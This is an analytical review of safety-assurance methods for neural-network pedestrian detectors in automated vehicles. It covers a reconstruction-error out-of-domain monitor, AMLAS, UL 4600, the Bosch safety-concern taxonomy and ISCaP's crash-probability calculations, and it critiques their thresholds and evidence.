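PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

An average squared error of 0.01 gives 20 decibels, and one of 0.05 gives 13. A low score therefore means a poor reconstruction and suggests unfamiliar input.

Valeo had made an earlier attempt in 2020, Nagel reports, when it tested a separate monitoring network from Bosch that also compressed and rebuilt images. The project partners had already drawn up a safety argument that used this network as evidence. Valeo tried several measures of reconstruction error and of distance between features, but none could separate familiar from unfamiliar conditions, so it concluded that it could not confirm the network's effectiveness for its intended use.

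Sämann and Gross tested the new monitor with Synthia, a set of computer-generated driving videos, because the project's own images had too little variety in weather and light. They trained on 2,392 images of dawn. They tested on 1,775 images of dawn on other routes, counted as in-domain, and 13,921 images of conditions such as night, fog, rain and winter, counted as out-of-domain.

The score of a single image was not enough to separate dawn images from the others. Dawn images mostly scored between 18 and 22 decibels and the others between 13 and 20, so the two groups clearly overlapped. Sämann and Gross therefore averaged the score over successive images to smooth out the outliers. Nagel reports that some overlap remained with ten images, or two seconds of video. With 50 images the two groups separated completely, which Sämann and Gross describe as 100 per cent correct detection.

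### How much the separation proves

The videos have five images a second, so 50 images take ten seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 139 metres in that time, a distance that Sämann and Gross do not calculate. Ten seconds may be acceptable as night falls, but it is too long when the car enters a fog bank, because it could reach a pedestrian before the monitor has a reliable result.

Sämann and Gross think a higher frame rate would probably shorten the delay. It might help less than they hope, because averaging relies on different images having different quirks, and 50 images from two seconds of driving are nearly identical.

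The perfect score also comes from fewer cases than images, because each case is a window of 50 images. If the windows do not overlap, the 1,775 dawn images provide only about 35. With no false alarms in 35 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, since 0.918 to the power of 35 is roughly 0.05. At one decision every ten seconds, that would mean a false alarm about every two minutes. The 13,921 other images provide about 278 windows, which gives an upper limit of about 1 per cent for missed alarms. Neither limit appears in the paper, and both are optimistic because neighbouring windows from the same virtual street are not independent.

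Complete separation means that some threshold would have sorted every window correctly, but Sämann and Gross do not name one. To use one in a car, engineers would have to set it in advance and then test it on new data, including real images and conditions close to the boundary, such as the last minutes of dawn.

The monitor is better suited to detecting changes in the whole scene than to detecting a single strange object. A pedestrian who is 50 pixels wide and 150 pixels high covers less than 1 per cent of a Synthia image. If that person wears an unfamiliar rain cape on an otherwise ordinary street, the cape will barely change the average score of 50 images. This is a serious limit for pedestrian detection, where one unusual person may be enough to cause an error.

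Sämann and Gross also checked whether the PSNR predicts how well the network segments an image. As expected, segmentation was much worse in the unfamiliar conditions. Among the dawn images, those with better reconstructions had very slightly better segmentations, but among the out-of-domain images this relation was reversed. Darkness may be part of the reason, since a nearly black image is easy to reconstruct and hard to segment. Given these results, the planning software could not use the PSNR as a running estimate of the network's accuracy.

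The training domain also differs from the ODD, although Nagel's account of the same experiment treats them as one. If the ODD includes rain but the training images do not, the monitor should raise an alarm in the rain even though the car is inside its ODD. That alarm would be useful because it would reveal a gap in the training data. But if the training images include snow and the ODD excludes it, the monitor may raise no alarm in snow, when the car should not be driving itself.

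The best-supported claim for a safety case is that adding the monitor does not make the segmentation worse, because the original weights are frozen. The second decoder does still need computing time. The experiment also provides evidence that reconstruction error can distinguish dawn from very different conditions in one simulated data set. To claim that the monitor protects pedestrians, engineers would need evidence that the alarm comes early enough and that the car can respond safely to it.

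### Evidence from inside the detector

Weight fusion and out-of-domain detection both leave the network a black box. Fusion produces another set of weights that nobody can interpret, and a reconstruction score doesn't show why the network classified something as a person. Feifel (2025), who co-authored the 2021 survey of AI safety methods with Sämann, instead built interpretability into a camera-based pedestrian detector for a doctoral dissertation at Oldenburg.

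Feifel's starting point is close to Sämann's. Changes in a vehicle's surroundings can expose functional insufficiencies in a network, so a safety argument needs verifiable evidence that the network works correctly. An interpretable detector could supply evidence for the goal Schwalbe and colleagues called correct internal logic, because engineers who can see which features it uses might notice if it relies on traffic lights instead of bodies.

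Interpretability helps to justify extending a test result to similar scenes, but it cannot replace testing. An engineer who confirms that a detector recognizes people by their heads and legs still has to measure how often it misses them at dusk.

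## Comparison with AMLAS, UL 4600 and other approaches

Suppose a carmaker must show that its automated car detects pedestrians at a crossing in time to stop. Engineers who follow the 2020 strategy would start with the network's weaknesses. They would still need to know how early the detector must find a pedestrian and how often it may fail, which both depend on the car and the road.

Other approaches start the safety argument from the car, or connect the car's safety to that of the neural network. The strategy paper discusses only one of them, a draft of the American standard UL 4600. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, appeared in February 2021, so Sämann's 2020 papers could not have considered it.

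### From the car's requirements to the detector

AMLAS stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Engineers use it to build the safety case for a single machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe six stages in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and engineers return to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a problem:

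1. Engineers take the safety requirements for the whole car and decide which of them the detector must meet. If another sensor can also find pedestrians without machine learning, they may ask less of the detector.
2. They translate these requirements into targets for a network, which must always cover performance and robustness. For example, the detector might have to identify anyone in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose.
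3. They specify data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. The people who gather the verification images look for realistic ways to make the network fail, and they hide these images from the developers.
4. Developers train several candidate networks, record the reasons for their choices and select the one that best meets the targets.
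5. Engineers who are sufficiently independent of the developers check every target with at least one test or formal proof.
6. Engineers install the network in the car, test the whole system in realistic scenarios and plan for the errors the network will still make. They also monitor their assumptions. If the detector is only meant for daylight, the car has to notice when it gets dark.

Each stage ends with an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks for project details. The top claim is that the detector meets the safety requirements allocated to it, and engineers support this with one branch on development and one on deployment. In the development branch, they argue that the network's targets validly translate the requirements and that the network meets those targets. They support the second claim directly with test results or proofs, and use the arguments about data and training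 to show why an assessor should trust those results.

The first pattern also contains an explicit assumption that the requirements for the detector are correct. The team responsible for the whole car has to justify those requirements and supply the acceptable level of risk, which it might take from existing standards, expert opinion or the performance of a comparable system. If that team asks for detection at 30 metres when the car needs 50, engineers could complete all six stages perfectly and still have an unsafe car.

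AMLAS therefore provides for the thresholds that Sämann's strategy lacks, but it has no comparable list of the ways neural networks fail. A team could work through Sämann's five insufficiencies in the second stage of AMLAS, where Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving robustness targets partly from the technology's "inherent failure modes".

AMLAS requires a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS together with SOTIF to the learned part of a pedestrian emergency braking system, reports 34 safety artefacts.

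### Putting numbers on a pedestrian crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), a group from Bosch and York, had already worked through a crossing example in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. They used an earlier, five-stage version of the York process. The car drives on British roads in daylight and varying weather, with a camera that takes 30 images a second. Its safety requirement is to stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. For the detector, this becomes three measurable targets:

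- When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must identify pedestrians who are on the crossing or within a metre of it.
- It must not miss a person in more than one of five frames.
- It must place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position.

The 50 metres are supposed to be the distance the car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road, losing about 20 km/h each second. But at that rate the car stops in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h, which takes only 25 metres. The other 25 metres would give the car 1.5 seconds to recognise the person and decide to brake. This margin is sensible, but Gauerhof and colleagues do not mention it, and an assessor should ask whether they intended it.

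They then derived requirements for the data and checked them against JAAD, a public collection of driving videos. JAAD had no British crossings, no people with disabilities, and nobody with an umbrella or a waterproof jacket. Most of its pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. A team that started from Sämann's "lack of generalization" might have found the same gaps, but here each gap breaks a written requirement, so somebody has to address it.

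The log-average miss rate averages the share of missed people over different rates of false alarms. For the trained detector, it was 29 per cent for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels tall. The smaller group matters most here because people look small from a distance.

Gauerhof and colleagues could not test the target of one miss in five frames because they lacked the software to evaluate whole sequences. An average miss rate is no substitute, because it doesn't show whether the misses are consecutive. A detector that misses a person in 60 of 300 frames averages one miss in five, but if those 60 frames are consecutive, the person goes undetected for two seconds at 30 frames per second.

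### A safety case for the whole vehicle

UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), requires a safety case for the whole "item", which can include infrastructure and support services as well as the vehicle. The standard provides long lists of prompts for what the safety case should address. These lists are deliberately incomplete, so developers have to add whatever else matters for their product and its ODD.

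UL 4600 does not prescribe a design. For the crossing, the developer must argue credibly that the car will detect and classify relevant objects with whatever sensors it has (UL, 2023). The standard also sets no minimum number of test miles. According to UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the standard, it contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable risk levels. Developers therefore have to justify their own thresholds. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that an independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable.

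Sämann and colleagues reviewed the draft together with an industry white paper and found many useful guidelines and requirements in both, but no "concise overview of the sources of DNN insufficiencies". Later editions do not appear to provide one. The changes listed for the second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), concern the safety case, hazards, sensors and object tracking, among other things. The third edition added autonomous trucks, a more precise definition of one kind of safety performance indicator, and requirements for how a vehicle behaves after an incident.

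The criticism is accurate, but it matters less for a standard like UL 4600 than it would for a guide to neural networks. The standard's scope, as listed by GlobalSpec, does include the effects of biased or incomplete training data. A team that follows it has to consider whether its training images include enough people in rain clothing, but needs another source to learn why a network might miss such people even when the images include enough of them.

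### Tracing a missed pedestrian to its source

Stephanie Abrecht and three colleagues at Bosch provide such a source in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, whose final version appeared in 2024. They define a safety concern as the source of a functional insufficiency in a network and connect it to the causal model in ISO 21448. In the rain-cape example, the safety concern is that the training images do not cover the ODD well enough. The missing box around the person, which Sämann and colleagues call an error, is in Abrecht and colleagues' terms an "output insufficiency" that can lead to dangerous driving.

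The 14 concerns fall into four groups: the open world, the data, the characteristics of neural networks, and their analysis and evaluation. Abrecht and colleagues contrast these concerns with Sämann's five insufficiencies, which they describe as missing properties of a network rather than underlying sources. The contrast is smaller than they suggest, because the strategy paper also lists "acquired reasons", including poor specification of the ODD and the data. But Abrecht and colleagues' list covers those reasons in much more detail, and its group on evaluation includes problems that Sämann's causes leave out.

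One of these is an evaluation that ignores safety. A detector can score well on average because the test contains many large, unobstructed pedestrians, even though it often misses a child behind a parked car. A bad test doesn't create a weakness in the network, so it fits the definition of a safety concern poorly, but it belongs in a safety case because it can hide such a weakness.

The Bosch group also separates problems from remedies. A missing bounding box may result from a rain cape or an adversarial sticker, and the two need different remedies. Conversely, combining a camera with a laser scanner can help with several concerns at once. This separation is a better basis for linking mechanisms to weaknesses, which Sämann and colleagues left to future work, but the Bosch group does not map all the links or set any thresholds.

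### How many missed frames cause a crash

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts supplier DENSO, discussed the thresholds in *The missing link*. They found the crossing study compelling, but objected that it offers no general way to derive a requirement for a component from one for the car. They proposed the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), a template that connects the car's safety argument with the detector's.

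Engineers start with a limit on the probability that a perception error causes a crash, and divide it among dangerous situations. For each situation they multiply three probabilities:

P(crash from this situation) = P(situation) × P(dangerous series of errors, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)

The detector mainly affects the second term. Engineers split that term further according to conditions that make perception harder, such as crowds or rain, and calculate it from the detector's single-frame error rate.

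Salay and colleagues demonstrated this with a stopped car ahead, not a pedestrian. Their automated car drives at up to 40 km/h and uses a laser scanner that records ten frames a second. They calculated that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, at the worst moment would cause a collision. The tracking software keeps track of the stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so it takes at least 14 misses to cause a crash.

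They tested the detector on recorded street scenes:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share of frames in which it missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit at 99 per cent confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.001% | 0.2% |

The 55 frames are the longest approach to a stopped car. The chance of a dangerous series of misses, weighted by how common crowded scenes are, is about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Salay and colleagues convert this into a crash probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. They also assume one such approach every 500 metres, so their result allows a crash about every 5,000 kilometres. This rate is a cautious upper limit, since they treat any 14 misses as a crash and assume the worst speed, but it would still be far too high as a safety target.

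Nearly nine tenths of the result comes from crowded scenes, largely because there were only 67 frames to test. More test data could reduce the limit without any change to the detector. A practical advantage of ISCaP is that engineers can see which missing evidence matters most.

The calculation assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. The same applies to pedestrians. If one person in 1,000 wears a cape that makes them invisible to the detector, the average miss rate rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the chance of a dangerous series of misses is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the result above. ISCaP therefore needs a good list of the detector's weaknesses to identify the conditions for which engineers must do a separate calculation.

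Its reasoning also shows that the crossing targets depend heavily on the car, so a detector that is good enough for one car could be dangerous in another. With the braking rate that Gauerhof and colleagues assume, the car has 1.5 seconds to spare at 50 metres, or 45 camera frames. The car in the ISCaP example can brake at no more than 2.86 m/s². From 60 km/h it would need 49 of the 50 metres to stop, so it could lose only about two frames.

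### Combining the approaches

| | Sämann's 2020 strategy | AMLAS | UL 4600 | Bosch's safety concerns | ISCaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the argument starts | Weaknesses of the network | Safety requirements for the car | Safety of the whole product | Sources of the network's weaknesses | Limit on crashes caused by perception |
| What engineers break down | Weaknesses, into five categories | Requirements, into targets for the network and its data | The safety claim, with the help of prompts | Sources, into 14 concerns | Crash probability, down to single frames |
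| Evidence | Metrics and documented development | Data checks, independent tests or proofs, tests in the car | Analysis, simulation, track and road tests | Evaluations that reflect safety relevance | Measured miss rates and vehicle simulation |
| Who sets thresholds | Left open | Experts or regulators, through the car's requirements | The developer, who must justify them | Left open | The team responsible for the car; engineers then divide the limit |
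| Link to the car | Some errors become failures | Requirements and integration tests | The car is part of the item | Causal chain from ISO 21448 | Calculated probability |

A carmaker could use all five for the crossing. UL 4600 would provide the structure for the car's safety case, and ISCaP would provide a limit on missed frames. Engineers could then follow AMLAS to develop and verify a detector that stays within that limit. The Bosch concerns and Sämann's insufficiencies would help them find conditions to test, and Sämann's mechanisms would give them options when the detector fails. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) likewise treats the standards as complementary, because ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 alone are insufficient from automation level 3 upwards. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls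 for a new engineering discipline that draws on both machine learning and systems engineering.

Sämann and colleagues equate reducing insufficiencies with increasing safety, whereas under ISCaP, engineers count only errors that can contribute to a crash. A new training method that helps the detector find distant pedestrians walking away from the road makes the network generalize better, but it does not make the crossing safer. ISCaP has the better rule for a safety case, provided that the list of dangerous situations is good.

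The two approaches differ in a similar way on explainability. Sämann and colleagues treat the lack of it as a weakness in itself, whereas AMLAS accepts interpretability as a safety requirement only if engineers can link it to a safety outcome. Engineers can often make that link, because interpretability helps justify applying test results from one crossing to another.

Efficiency, a third case, is one of Sämann's five categories, but Abrecht and colleagues treat slow computation as another property to evaluate, and AMLAS leaves much of it to deployment. The difference hardly matters as long as somebody measures the delay on the car's own hardware, but efficiency is easier to forget when it has no entry of its own among the 14 concerns.

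Systems that train perception and planning together are harder for most of these methods to handle. Abrecht and colleagues limit their list to perception and note that such end-to-end systems raise additional challenges. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS, also concentrates on traditional components such as image classifiers rather than generative models. If a single network turns camera images into steering and braking, it may never produce a box around the pedestrian. Engineers then have no missed frames to count, and ISCaP's separation of perception from driving no longer holds. UL 4600 still applies because it prescribes no technology, but the developer would have to find another way to show that the car had detected the pedestrian.
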